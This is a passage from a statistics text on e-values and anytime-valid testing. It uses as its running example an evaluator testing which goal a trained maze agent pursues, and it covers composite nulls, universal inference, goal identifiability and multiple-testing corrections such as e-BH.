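Ramdas and Wang require the product to include every study that anyone starts, even those with e-values below 1. The teams must also decide how to combine a new e-value with the old ones before they see the new data. A single e-value of zero makes the whole product zero. To prevent this, the teams can agree to bet only half of the accumulated wealth on each new study, so that an e-value of E multiplies the total by (1 + E)/2. A study with an e-value of zero then reduces a total of 16 to 8 instead of 0.

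Medical researchers can use such a running product to combine trials. Ramdas and colleagues describe a design by Ter Schure and Grünwald, ALL-IN meta-analysis, in which trials of the same treatment contribute to one total that anyone can update at any time. If each trial has its own e-process, observations from different trials can arrive interleaved. Ramdas and Wang imagine countries watching such a total for a vaccine, with some acting when it reaches 20 and others waiting until it reaches 100. Teams testing the same agent could likewise share a total, and whoever decides about deployment could require a higher total than whoever decides about further research.

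### Averaging e-values from the same trials

E-values computed from the same data can't be safely multiplied. Suppose two analysts watch the same recordings, and each makes the exit bet. Multiplying their results gives a factor of 16 for every exit move and 1/16 for every coin move. If the agent is pursuing the coin goal, the average factor is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 3.25 per trial, so on average the apparent evidence against the coin goal grows rapidly even though that goal is true.

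The average of the two e-values is always a valid e-value, however strongly they depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. For example, one analyst might score which object the agent reached, and another might score which way it first turned. If their e-values are 64 and 4, the evaluator can report 34 without knowing how the two scores are related. Ramdas and Wang prove that averaging is essentially the best method that treats all the e-values alike and doesn't require knowing how they are related. Whenever another valid method of this kind gives a result above 1, the average is at least as large.

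Reporting only the 64 would be cheating. Ramdas and colleagues use the term "e-hacking" for trying several bets on the same data and reporting the most profitable one. In a single corridor trial, the best bet chosen with hindsight returns 5 after an exit move and 1.25 after a coin move, so it averages 2 under the coin goal instead of 1. E-values stay valid however early or often the results are checked, but not if trials are dropped or bets are chosen after seeing the data.

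They may make such abuses easier to spot, though, since reviewers can work out the alternative hypothesis from the bet. An evaluator who registers the exit bet in advance is in effect stating that the agent might go to the exit 80% of the time. Reviewers can ask whether that is plausible before anyone runs a trial.

### Choosing alpha after seeing the data

Suppose an evaluator has set alpha at 0.05 and the wealth reaches 256. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) shows that, with e-values, the evaluator can then report a rejection at 0.01, or take a more drastic step than originally planned, without breaking the guarantee. With an ordinary p-value, either choice would break it.

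Grünwald replaces the error rate with an expected loss. For example, an evaluator might be able to do nothing, test the agent further, retrain it, or scrap it. If the agent seeks the coin, the losses from these actions are 0, 20, 100 and 500, and the evaluator wants the expected loss in that case to be at most 1. With only the first two actions, this is an ordinary test with an alpha of 1/20.

A natural rule for p-values is to take the strongest action whose loss, multiplied by the p-value, is at most 1. The evaluator then orders more testing for a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, retrains the agent for one between 0.002 and 0.01, and scraps it below that. If the null is true and every p-value is equally likely, the expected loss is

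0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6

which is 2.6 times the limit. In Grünwald's calculations, the excess can grow without bound as the list of actions gets longer. The same thing can happen when there are only two actions to choose from but someone picks them after seeing the data, for example a manager who considers scrapping the agent only if the evidence looks overwhelming.

With an e-value, the evaluator can take the strongest action whose loss, if the null is true, is no greater than the e-value. For example, an e-value of 256 justifies retraining the agent if the loss from doing so wrongly is at most 256, but it doesn't justify scrapping the agent if that loss would be higher. Because the e-value averages at most 1 under the null, the expected loss under the null is also at most 1, no matter who proposed the actions or when.

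The argument also works in reverse. If a rule keeps the expected loss within 1 for every possible list of actions, the largest loss it could incur on the data at hand has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, which makes it an e-value. Grünwald concludes that every sensible rule of this kind relies on an e-value, even if its user doesn't know it.

Grünwald's guarantee is about the average over everything the evaluator might have done. It does not imply that 1% of the rejections reported at a level of 0.01 are false. It also applies to the wealth when the evaluator stops, not to the highest wealth along the way. If the wealth reaches 64 but the evaluator keeps going and it falls to 4, the rejection at an alpha of 0.05 still stands, because Ville's inequality covers the whole path. But the e-value is now 4, and the evaluator can't use the earlier 64 to justify anything new.

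### What the flexibility costs

An evaluator who knows when the trials will end can do better with an ordinary test. The seven-trial majority test catches 97% of exit-seeking agents, with a false rejection rate of 3.3%, while the exit bettor reaches 20 within seven trials for only 88% of them. The bettor's threshold is 20 because more trials might follow, whereas the majority test rejects at a likelihood ratio as low as 4. But the bettor needs only 4.5 trials on average, counting seven for each test that doesn't reject, and the evaluator can run an eighth trial without invalidating the test.

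Ramdas and Wang point out that the lost power comes from the choice of bet, because any test can be turned into an e-value. A bet that pays 30 if at least four of the seven moves go to the exit, and nothing otherwise, is fair under the coin goal and leads to rejection in exactly the same cases as the majority test. But when it pays nothing, the bettor has no money left to continue the test.

When the agent's behavior is only slightly at odds with the goal, the gap can be wide. Sixteen exit moves in 50 trials give a p-value of 0.031 in a test planned for 50 trials. The bettor who learns the exit share by adding one imaginary move to each object would have a wealth of only 1.2, and even the best fixed division of the money, chosen in hindsight, would have reached only 7.3. Grünwald gives a comparable figure for estimates: an e-value version of a 95% confidence interval for the mean of normal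 data is about 1.4 times as wide as the standard one, so matching the standard width takes nearly twice as many observations. Grünwald considers the added flexibility worth the extra observations, but an evaluator who can't extend the test and will make only one decision has little use for it.

A bettor's losses are also very weak evidence for the goal. The SPRT can accept the coin goal because it assumes that the agent seeks either the coin or the exit. A test that only bets against the coin goal makes no such assumption, and the bettor may simply have bet badly. Suppose an agent goes to the exit on 30% of trials, which contradicts the coin goal's 20%. The exit bet loses money against this agent, with a growth of −0.555 per trial, and the nearest-object bet loses slowly as well. Both bettors' wealth would shrink toward zero, as it would if the coin goal were true. A bettor who learns from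 past trials would eventually reject the goal, but typically only after well over a hundred trials.

To get evidence for the coin goal, the evaluator has to bet against its rivals. A second bettor can bet against the exit goal at odds that are fair if the agent seeks the exit. Once moves toward the coin outnumber moves toward the exit by three, this bettor's wealth reaches 20 and the exit goal is rejected. But an agent that heads for the nearest object would also produce such a lead sooner or later, so the evaluator still can't favor the coin goal over goals that nobody has bet against.

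## Goals held by agents of unknown competence

An agent that goes to the exit on 30% of trials may still want the coin, even though the coin goal predicts 20%. That prediction assumes a rationality parameter b of 1.386, and a coin-seeking agent with a b of 0.847 goes to the exit 30% of the time. An evaluator who rejected the coin goal would be treating a wrong guess about the agent's skill as evidence about its goal.

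The problem gets worse as the agent gets less competent. With a b of 0.405, a coin-seeker goes to the exit on 40% of trials. The exit bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by 4 after an exit move and by 1/4 after a coin move, so its average multiplier is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 1.75, and it is no longer a fair bet. Exit moves get three ahead of coin moves at some point with probability (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%, so a test with a nominal limit of 5% would wrongly reject the coin goal that often.

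Here b is a *nuisance parameter*, an unknown quantity that affects the agent's behavior but isn't what is being tested. The usual remedy is to widen the null hypothesis to "the agent pursues the coin, with some b of at least 0.405". This hypothesis is *composite* because it doesn't fix every probability, as a *simple* hypothesis would. An e-value for a composite null must have an expected value of at most 1 under every b that the null allows.

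### Betting against the clumsiest coin-seeker

In the corridor, a b of at least 0.405 means that the agent goes to the coin with a probability p of at least 0.6. Suppose the bettor still suspects an exit-seeker that goes to the coin 20% of the time, but now computes the likelihood ratio against a coin probability of 0.6 instead of 0.8. An exit move multiplies the wealth by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a coin move multiplies it by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. For an agent with coin probability p, the average multiplier is

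p × 1/3 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 5p/3

The expected factor by which the bettor's wealth changes on each trial is 1 at p = 0.6 and falls as p rises, to 0.67 at p = 0.8 and 1/3 at p = 1. The bettor therefore has no expected profit on any trial against a coin-seeker covered by the null, so the argument behind Ville's inequality still applies and the evaluator can reject at a wealth of 20. The chance of falsely rejecting a coin-seeker is 3.6% at p = 0.6 and about 0.06% at p = 0.8.

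The wider null costs speed. If the agent seeks the exit, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln(1/3) = 0.335

per trial, down from 0.832 when b was known. Dividing ln 20 by the growth rate gives about 9 trials to reach a wealth of 20, instead of 3.6. Counting overshoot, the true averages are about 10 and 5. Five exit moves in a row now reject the coin goal, where three were enough before.

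The agent that heads for the nearest object is much harder to tell apart from a coin-seeker, because it goes to the coin half the time and so behaves almost like a coin-seeker that goes there 60% of the time. The best bet puts half the money on the exit, which multiplies the wealth by 1.25 when the agent goes to the exit and by 0.833 when it goes to the coin. The logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of only 0.020 per trial, compared with 0.223 when b was known, so rejection takes about 147 trials instead of 13.

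### The reverse information projection

It was easy to guess that the bettor should bet against 0.6. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, give a general method for finding such bets:

- Choose an alternative, such as the exit goal with a coin probability of 0.2.
- Among all the distributions in the null, and all weighted averages of them, find the one with the smallest KL divergence from the alternative. This is the *reverse information projection*.
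- Divide the probability of the data under the alternative by their probability under the projection.

In the corridor, the divergence of the exit goal from a coin-seeker is 0.832 at p = 0.8, 0.534 at p = 0.7 and 0.335 at p = 0.6. The projection is the coin-seeker at p = 0.6 because its divergence is the smallest, and that divergence, 0.335, is also the growth rate of the bet.

The projection gives a valid bet because the ratio's expected value is at most 1 under every coin-seeker in the null. If some coin-seeker gave the ratio a higher expected value, blending a little of that coin-seeker's distribution into the projection would bring it closer to the alternative, which is impossible because the projection is already as close as possible.

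Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, prove that a best bet of this kind exists for any null and any single alternative, with no further conditions. They call it the *numeraire*, a finance term for the asset used to measure the value of all others. If the alternative is true, the expected ratio of any other e-value to the numeraire is at most 1, and the numeraire has the highest expected logarithm.

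They also work out a family of cases that includes the corridor. The logarithm of the odds of a coin move is b for a coin-seeker and −b for an exit-seeker, so agents with either goal can be placed on a single line, with all the coin-seekers above 0.405 and the suspected exit-seeker at −1.386. In this family, the projection is always the edge of the null nearest the alternative. This result is specific to problems with one unknown number. In a maze with several routes, reversing the sign of b doesn't turn a coin-seeker into an exit-seeker, and the projection may be a blend of several levels of competence that the evaluator has to compute numerically.

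The ratio resembles a Bayes factor, the Bayesian measure of evidence that averages the likelihood over a prior under each hypothesis, but most Bayes factors are not e-values for a composite null. Suppose the evaluator considers coin probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 equally likely and uses their average, 0.7, in the denominator. An exit move then multiplies the wealth by 2.67 and a coin move by 0.286. The average multiplier is 1.24 for a coin-seeker at 0.6 and 0.76 for one at 0.8. The bet is fair only on average over the two, so the clumsy agent at 0.6 is no longer protected against false rejection.

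The projection avoids this by putting all the weight on 0.6, though few evaluators would describe their beliefs that way. Bon and Robert (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, object that when an evaluator multiplies e-values from successive tests, only the first can be interpreted as a coherent Bayes factor. This matters if the evaluator wants a posterior probability for the goal, but it doesn't affect the error guarantee.

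### Universal inference

Computing the projection can be difficult, and often no simple formula exists. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, offer a method that only requires finding the b under which the observed behavior is most probable. In its sequential form, the evaluator keeps two running quantities:

- The numerator is a product of predictions. Before each trial, the evaluator estimates the agent's behavior from earlier trials only, then records the probability this estimate gave to the move the agent actually made.
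- The denominator is the largest probability that any coin-seeker in the null gives to the whole record so far. The evaluator recomputes it after every trial, because the best-fitting b changes.

The evaluator rejects the coin goal when the ratio reaches 1/alpha.

Suppose the agent goes to the exit twice, then to the coin, then to the exit twice more. The evaluator predicts each move from the moves so far plus one imaginary move to each object. It gives the agent's actual moves probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4, 3/5 and 2/3, whose product is 0.0333. Only 20% of the moves went to the coin, so the best-fitting coin-seeker is the least competent one allowed, which goes to the coin with probability p = 0.6. The denominator is therefore 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.01536, and the ratio is 2.2. If the agent had gone to the coin four times out of five, the best fit would have been p = 0.8 and the ratio 0.4.

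The proof of validity compares the evaluator with a hypothetical bettor who knows the coin-seeker's true b and bets according to the evaluator's predictions. The bettor's wealth is the evaluator's numerator divided by the probability of the record under the true b, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that this wealth ever reaches 20. The evaluator divides by the probability under the best-fitting b, which is at least as large, so the evaluator's ratio never exceeds the bettor's wealth and the same limit applies to it.

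Larsson and colleagues prove that universal inference can always be improved on in principle, because the largest null probability is never smaller than the probability under the projection. But in the corridor, the loss doesn't delay the test if the evaluator bets on a fixed alternative of 0.2. Whenever the ratio is near 20, coin moves make up less than 40% of the record, so the best-fitting coin-seeker is the one at 0.6 and the two methods give the same number. They differ only when the agent mostly goes to the coin, and then neither is close to rejecting.

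The loss can be larger in other problems. Wasserman and colleagues also describe a fixed-sample version, which estimates the alternative from half of the data and computes the ratio on the other half. For normal data with many unknown means, they calculate that the squared radius of the region this version can't reject is about four times that of the standard method. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) puts the typical loss of efficiency at a factor of about 2 to 4 in problems without nuisance parameters where the standard test works.

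Wasserman and colleagues recommend the method mainly for irregular problems, where no standard test has a proven error rate. An evaluator's problem is likely to be irregular, because an agent's planning may depend on b in complicated ways. If the largest null probability is too hard to compute, the evaluator can divide by any known upper bound on it, which makes the test slower but keeps it valid.

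### When the exit-seeker may be clumsy too

So far the alternative has been a competent exit-seeker. If the agent seeks the exit with a b of only 0.405, it goes to the coin 40% of the time. The bet that multiplies the wealth by 2 or 1/3 then lowers the logarithm of the wealth by an average of 0.024 per trial, so the test may never reject the coin goal, even though it is false.

Grünwald and colleagues choose the bet with the fastest growth in the worst case. If both goals have the same minimum competence, the bet compares the two most similar agents, an exit-seeker that goes to the coin 40% of the time and a coin-seeker that goes there 60% of the time. It multiplies the wealth by 1.5 after an exit move and by 2/3 after a coin move. With the clumsy exit-seeker, log wealth grows by an average of 0.081 per trial, so the test takes about 37 trials. With the competent one, it grows by 0.243 instead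 of 0.335, so the test takes about 12 trials instead of 9. This bet suits an evaluator who has no idea how skilled the agent is and wants protection against the slowest case.

A mixture with half the money on each of two alternatives always has at least half the wealth it would have had with everything on the better one, so its log wealth is never more than ln 2, or 0.69, lower. Making up that full shortfall takes about two extra trials if log wealth grows by 0.335 per trial, and about 34 if it grows by 0.020.

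The evaluator can also mix over every possible probability of an exit move, with equal weights. In two-outcome trials, this is the same as predicting each move from past moves plus one imaginary move to each object, so the numerator in the universal inference example was already a mixture. Not knowing the exit-seeker's competence again lengthens the test. For an agent that goes to the exit 80% of the time, it takes about 13 trials on average, compared with 10 for an evaluator who guessed the 80% correctly.

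Other ways of predicting from past data can do worse than a mixture. In *Almost Optimal Sequential Tests of Discrete Composite Hypotheses*, Fellouris and Tartakovsky (2012) note that plugging in an estimate from earlier observations generally gives a less efficient test, because each estimate uses less information than one based on all the data. When the null is simple and the list of alternatives is finite, as in their setting, the expected length of a mixture test stays within a constant of the optimum under every alternative.

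### Why the evaluator can't use the best fit on both sides

The *generalized likelihood ratio* divides the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting alternative by their likelihood under the best-fitting null hypothesis, with both hypotheses chosen after seeing all the data. It is the standard statistic for composite hypotheses in tests with a fixed sample size. In regular problems with large samples, theory gives a threshold for it.

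The guarantee fails for a test that compares the ratio with a threshold of 20 after every trial. A single exit move gives a ratio of 1/0.4 = 2.5, because the best-fitting alternative in hindsight is an agent that always goes to the exit. A single coin move gives a ratio of 1. For a coin-seeker at p = 0.6, the average ratio after one trial is therefore 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6, above the limit of 1 for an e-value. The false rejection rate for this agent is 4.0% after ten trials and passes 5% at the nineteenth. By the law of the iterated logarithm, it approaches 100% as the trials continue.

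Tartakovsky traces the difficulty to Wald's argument, which compares the probabilities of whole sequences under two hypotheses. If the hypothesis in the numerator is chosen to fit each sequence, the numerators no longer form a probability distribution over sequences, and the argument doesn't apply. Averaging over both the null and the alternative makes the argument apply again, but it then limits only the average error over the null. Tartakovsky prefers to keep the largest null probability in the denominator and use either a mixture or predictions from earlier data in the numerator. This limits the error for every member of the null, including the least competent coin-seeker.

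An evaluator can safely choose the best alternative from a finite list by giving each alternative a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplying each likelihood ratio by its weight before taking the largest. The result can't exceed the mixture with the same weights, so it is valid whenever the mixture is. Fellouris and Tartakovsky found that the two perform essentially alike. The evaluator might still prefer the mixture because it is never smaller.

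### When no single trial counts against the null

A composite null can also contain different goals. Suppose an evaluator wants to reject the claim that the agent pursues either the coin or the exit, with a known b of 1.386, and suspects that it heads for the nearest object. On a single trial, the probability that the agent chooses the coin is one half under both an even blend of the two goals and the nearest-object goal. The projection is that blend, so the ratio is 1 on every trial and the product remains 1 however many trials are run.

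Pairs of trials are informative, however. A coin-seeker or an exit-seeker makes the same move in both trials 68% of the time, while the nearest-object agent does so 50% of the time. A pair with different moves therefore gives an e-value of 0.5/0.32 = 1.56, and a pair with the same move gives 0.5/0.68 = 0.74. The evaluator can multiply these values across pairs. Grünwald and colleagues report the same difficulty in comparing two proportions, where single observations allow no useful bet but batches do.

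An e-value designed for pairs can fail if the evaluator stops in the middle of one. Suppose the evaluator runs the second trial only if the first move went to the exit, and otherwise reports the single-trial value of 1. If the agent seeks the coin, the expected value is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 1.56 + 0.2 × 0.74) = 1.08

which is above the limit. The projection gives a valid e-value for a sample of planned size, but in this example it doesn't give an e-process.

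Universal inference always produces an e-process, as Ramdas and colleagues point out. It divides the probability of the record under the nearest-object goal by the larger of its probabilities under the other two goals. The record must therefore be more probable under the nearest-object goal than under either of the others, just as in the matrix SPRT. After seven moves to each object, the ratio is 22.7 and the evaluator can reject both of the other goals. After eight moves to one object and six to the other, it is 5.7, while the projection for a planned sample of 14 trials gives 10.7. The evaluator loses nearly half of the e-value in that case but can stop at any time. When the projection does produce an e-process, as it did for the coin-seekers of unknown competence, Ramdas and colleagues note that it dominates universal inference.

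### The competence floor

The minimum b of 0.405 was arbitrary, and the choice matters a great deal. This table shows what happens as the evaluator lowers the floor, with the number of trials estimated as ln 20 divided by the growth rate of the best bet for each agent:

| Lowest b allowed | Lowest coin probability | Trials to reject, agent seeks exit (b = 1.386) | Trials to reject, agent seeks nearest object |
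|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 0.847 | 0.70 | 5.6 | 34 |
| 0.405 | 0.60 | 9 | 147 |
| 0.201 | 0.55 | 12 | 596 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 16 | never |

In the first row, the null includes every coin-seeker with a b of at least 1.386, yet the test is as fast as if b were known to be exactly 1.386. This is because more competent coin-seekers are even less likely to go to the exit.

At b = 0, an agent behaves the same way whatever its goal, so an agent that goes to each object half the time is compatible with any goal. The evaluator can still reject the coin goal for a competent exit-seeker that goes to the exit 80% of the time, because no coin-seeker goes there that often. But as an exit-seeker's competence falls toward zero, the number of trials needed to reject the coin goal grows without limit.

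A floor therefore makes the question answerable and sets a minimum for what counts as "pursuing" a goal. Few people would say that an agent pursues the coin if it goes there 51% of the time. The verdict should also state the floor, because the evaluator has rejected only the claim that the agent pursues the coin at least that reliably. The test's error guarantee doesn't cover an agent that wants the coin but pursues it less reliably than that. The range below the floor resembles Tartakovsky's indifference zone, except that the evaluator may care very much about a weak preference for coins that further training could strengthen.

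A lower bound on b is also a lower bound on how strongly the agent prefers its goal, because a skilled agent with a slight preference for the coin looks the same as a clumsy agent with a strong preference for it.

### Goals and planners

An agent with a negative b tends to choose the worse option. A coin-seeker with a b of −1.386 would go to the exit 80% of the time, as would an exit-seeker with a b of 1.386, so no corridor trial could tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) build a general argument on such cases in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

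Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, since one such planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is. Knowing what an agent does in every situation therefore doesn't determine what it wants. Trying enough environments removes other ambiguities about goals, but not this one.

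The theorem implies that the test has no power if the null hypothesis allows the coin goal with any planner. One such planner produces exactly the moves the evaluator recorded, so the largest probability of those moves under the null is 1. The numerator cannot exceed 1 either, so the ratio is never greater than 1 and cannot reach the threshold of 20.

A natural reply is that such planners are absurdly contrived and that a sensible observer would prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains a policy also allows one to compute that policy, so a description of the pair is already nearly a description of the policy. From the policy, a few extra lines of code produce any of three degenerate explanations:

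- the agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces this policy;
- the agent wants to do exactly what it does in each situation, and greedily does so;
- the agent wants to avoid doing what it does, and its planner always picks the worst action.

All three explanations are within a small constant of the shortest possible length. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in any explanation also gives another explanation of about the same length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an agent that wants the coin and plans well from one that hates the coin and plans as badly as possible.

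These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, which is reasonable but can't be proven. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that for humans the correct explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, because human biases are so numerous and specific. Their evidence includes disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational. The conjecture may not apply to a simple maze agent, whose true goal and planner might have a very short description, but even then the correct explanation would only tie with the degenerate ones on simplicity.

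### Restricting the planner and measuring its skill

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about planners or rewards that can't be inferred from behavior. They call these *normative assumptions*. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. The Boltzmann rule with a positive floor on b is one such assumption. It rules out the planner that ignores its goal and the one that always picks the worst action.

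A less restrictive null could include several kinds of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers an agent's preferences together with specific biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead. They also cite an attempt to learn the planner, starting from the Boltzmann rule and adjusting it to fit a systematically irrational agent. In universal inference, the evaluator can add such planners to the null by using the largest probability that any of them gives to the observed actions. The evaluator then rejects the coin goal only if it explains the actions poorly under every planner on the list. Adding a planner can raise the denominator but never lower it, so a longer list makes a rejection more convincing but slower. Agents whose planners are not on the list remain a separate problem.

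The evaluator can also measure competence directly, using trials in which both goals call for the same behavior. If the coin and the exit are together at one end of the corridor and nothing is at the other, a coin-seeker and an exit-seeker both head for the same end. Such trials provide no evidence about which goal the agent has, but they do show how reliably it achieves its goal. Suppose the agent reaches the shared end in 800 of 1,000 trials. An agent whose probability of reaching it is 0.76 or less would do that well less than 1% of the time, so the evaluator can raise the floor from 0.6 to 0.76. To keep the total false rejection rate within 5%, the evaluator allows 1% for a mistaken floor and 4% for the test, which raises the threshold from 20 to 25. If the agent heads for the nearest object, rejecting the coin goal now takes about 20 corridor trials instead of 147. The evaluator may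 not need to run the 1,000 competence trials, because records of training or routine testing may already contain them.

The calculation assumes that the agent is equally competent in both kinds of trial, which could easily be false. The agent trained in mazes where the coin lay at the exit, and it may recognize the coin less reliably anywhere else. An evaluator could check by placing the coin alone at one end, with no exit in sight, but a poor result could again mean either a lack of interest or a lack of skill.

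Trials where the goals agree also rule out one of the perverse explanations. A coin-seeker with a negative b would avoid the shared end, so an agent that usually goes there isn't a coin-seeker of that kind. But an agent that wants to stay away from the exit and tends to choose the worse option would behave like an exit-seeker on these trials and on all others. As long as the agent's planner stays the same, an evaluator who only needs to predict its behavior doesn't need to tell these two explanations apart. If further training improved the planner without changing the goal, the exit-seeker would go to the exit more reliably, and the other agent would start to avoid it.

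## Rejecting goals from a long list

An evaluator usually has several candidate goals to test. A maze agent's goal might be the coin, the exit, the nearest object, the left-hand wall or any of dozens of other things, and the evaluator hopes to reject most of them. Testing every goal creates more opportunities for a false rejection. How much that matters depends on how many of the hypotheses can be true at once.

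### When exactly one goal is true

Suppose the list includes the agent's goal and no two goals on it can both be true. The evaluator runs an e-process against each goal, using the same trials for all of them, and rejects a goal when its e-process reaches 20. Rejecting the true goal is the only possible false rejection, and by Ville's inequality the probability that its e-process ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The surviving goals therefore include the true one with probability at least 95% whenever the evaluator stops, and the threshold needs no correction for the length of the list.

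In the corridor, the bettor against each goal can start by putting half the money on each of the other two goals. For the earlier record of 11 coin moves and 4 exit moves, the e-values are about 10,000 against the exit goal, 2.3 against the nearest-object goal and 0.11 against the coin goal. If the e-values against the nearest-object and coin goals never reached 20, both goals stay on the list, as they did with the pairwise ratios.

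The tests can also reject every goal on the list. If the true goal is on the list, this happens with probability at most 5%, so rejecting every goal suggests that the list is incomplete or that the behavioral model is wrong. A single survivor is not conclusive either, because if the true goal is missing from the list, the survivor may only be the listed goal whose predictions are closest to the agent's behavior.

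### What a longer list costs

A longer list makes the test slower. With M goals, the bettor against the coin goal doesn't know which of the M − 1 rivals is true and must split the money among them. If the shares are equal, the share bet on the true goal must grow by a factor of 20 × (M − 1), rather than 20, to reach the threshold by itself. This adds ln(M − 1) to the evidence needed.

If the agent seeks the exit and the exit goal is the coin goal's only rival, the test rejects the coin goal once the exit is three moves ahead, which takes 5 trials on average. With ten goals on the list, the exit must be four moves ahead, which takes 6.7 trials, and with a hundred it must be six ahead, which takes 10. These figures ignore any money won on the other rivals, and such winnings can only make the test faster. A long list delays the test more when evidence accumulates slowly. For an agent that heads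 for the nearest object, a list of a hundred goals adds about 21 trials to the roughly 13 otherwise needed.

The elimination version of the matrix SPRT needs a similar amount of extra evidence as the list grows, because it drops a goal only when a single rival beats it by a factor of (M − 1)/alpha. Dividing the bet among the rivals is never slower, and it can be faster because it adds up the winnings from several rivals.

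Several things can reduce the extra evidence needed. If a third of the rivals predict the same behavior as the exit goal, together they hold a third of the money, and the extra evidence falls from ln(M − 1) to ln 3. An evaluator who strongly suspects the exit can put half the money on it before the first trial, which limits the extra evidence to ln 2 if the suspicion is right. A bettor who learns the share of exit moves from past trials doesn't need a list of rivals. This works well in the corridor, where a single number describes the agent's behavior, but in a maze with many routes the bettor has much more to learn, and betting on specific rivals may be faster.

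### When several hypotheses can be true

More than one goal on the list can be true of the same agent. If the coin is small and yellow, an agent might fit the descriptions "goes for coins", "goes for yellow objects" and "goes for small objects". An evaluator might also test the coin goal on ten checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved at different stages of training, or on one agent in ten kinds of maze. All ten hypotheses could then be true, and each could be falsely rejected. If ten independent checkpoints all seek the coin and the evaluator makes the exit bet against each, every bet has a 1/64 chance of ever reaching the threshold of 20, so the chance of at least one false rejection is 14.6%.

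Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, treat the two most common ways of measuring such errors within one theory:

- The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false rejection.
- The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of rejections that are false, counting the share as zero if there are no rejections.

Controlling the false discovery rate suits an evaluator who is screening 200 kinds of maze to choose which to examine further, since a few mistakes waste only a little effort. It is a poor choice if one of the hypotheses describes a dangerous goal, because the few false rejections it permits might include that one. It can also be meaningless when the goals exclude one another. If the agent is pursuing exactly one of ten goals, an evaluator could reject all ten without running a trial, and the false discovery rate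 would be 10%.

### Controlling the family-wise error rate

The simplest correction, *e-Bonferroni*, multiplies the threshold by the number of hypotheses K. Each true hypothesis is then rejected with probability at most alpha/K, so the chance of any false rejection is at most alpha, even if the tests depend on one another. For the ten checkpoints, the threshold rises from 20 to 200, so the exit must lead by four trials instead of three. The chance of any false rejection falls to 3.8%, and rejecting the coin goal for an exit-seeking checkpoint takes 6.7 trials on average instead of 5.

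*Closed testing* uses the evidence more fully. It tests every combination of hypotheses, meaning the claim that all hypotheses in the combination are true, and rejects a hypothesis only if it rejects every combination that includes it. The evaluator can test a combination by averaging its members' e-values, which is valid however the e-values depend on one another. Rejecting any true hypothesis requires rejecting the combination of all the true ones, which happens with probability at most alpha.

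Suppose an evaluator tests ten overlapping descriptions of one agent's goal at an alpha of 0.1, and the e-values are 120, 60, 40, 26, 18, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. Bonferroni's correction sets a threshold of 10/0.1 = 100, so it rejects only the first. Closed testing covers 1,023 combinations of hypotheses, but for each hypothesis the evaluator only has to check the worst combination, which includes that hypothesis and all the others with e-values below 10. The five e-values below 10 fall short of it by a total of 39.5. To make up this shortfall, a hypothesis needs an e-value of at least 10 + 39.5 = 49.5, so closed testing rejects the hypotheses with e-values of 120 and 60. If all the other e-values were zero, closed testing would require an e-value of 100, the same as Bonferroni's threshold.

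### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas introduced *e-BH* in 2022 as an e-value version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the standard method for controlling the false discovery rate with p-values. The evaluator sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(alpha × k). The procedure rejects the hypotheses with the k largest e-values. With ten hypotheses and an alpha of 0.1, the cut-off is 100/k:

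| k | k-th largest e-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 26 | 25 |
| 5 | 18 | 20 |
| 6 | 4 | 16.7 |

The remaining e-values are also far below their cut-offs, which never fall under 10, so e-BH rejects four hypotheses.

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) includes a short proof that the method works:

- If e-BH rejects k hypotheses, each of them has an e-value of at least K/(alpha × k), so 1/k is at most alpha/K times that e-value.
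- Each false rejection adds 1/k to the false share. The false share is therefore at most alpha/K times the sum of the e-values of all the true hypotheses.
- Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1. If K₀ hypotheses are true, the expected false share is at most alpha × K₀/K, which is no more than alpha.

The proof adds up expected values, and the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related. This matters when the same trials test every goal, because one unusual run of moves can raise many e-values together. The original procedure for p-values needs an assumption about dependence. Without it, the false discovery rate can be as high as alpha times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 2.9 times alpha for ten hypotheses (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025, *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*). A newer version never rejects fewer hypotheses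 than the original, but its guarantee also relies on a form of positive dependence (Goeman, 2026, *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*).

### Closed e-BH

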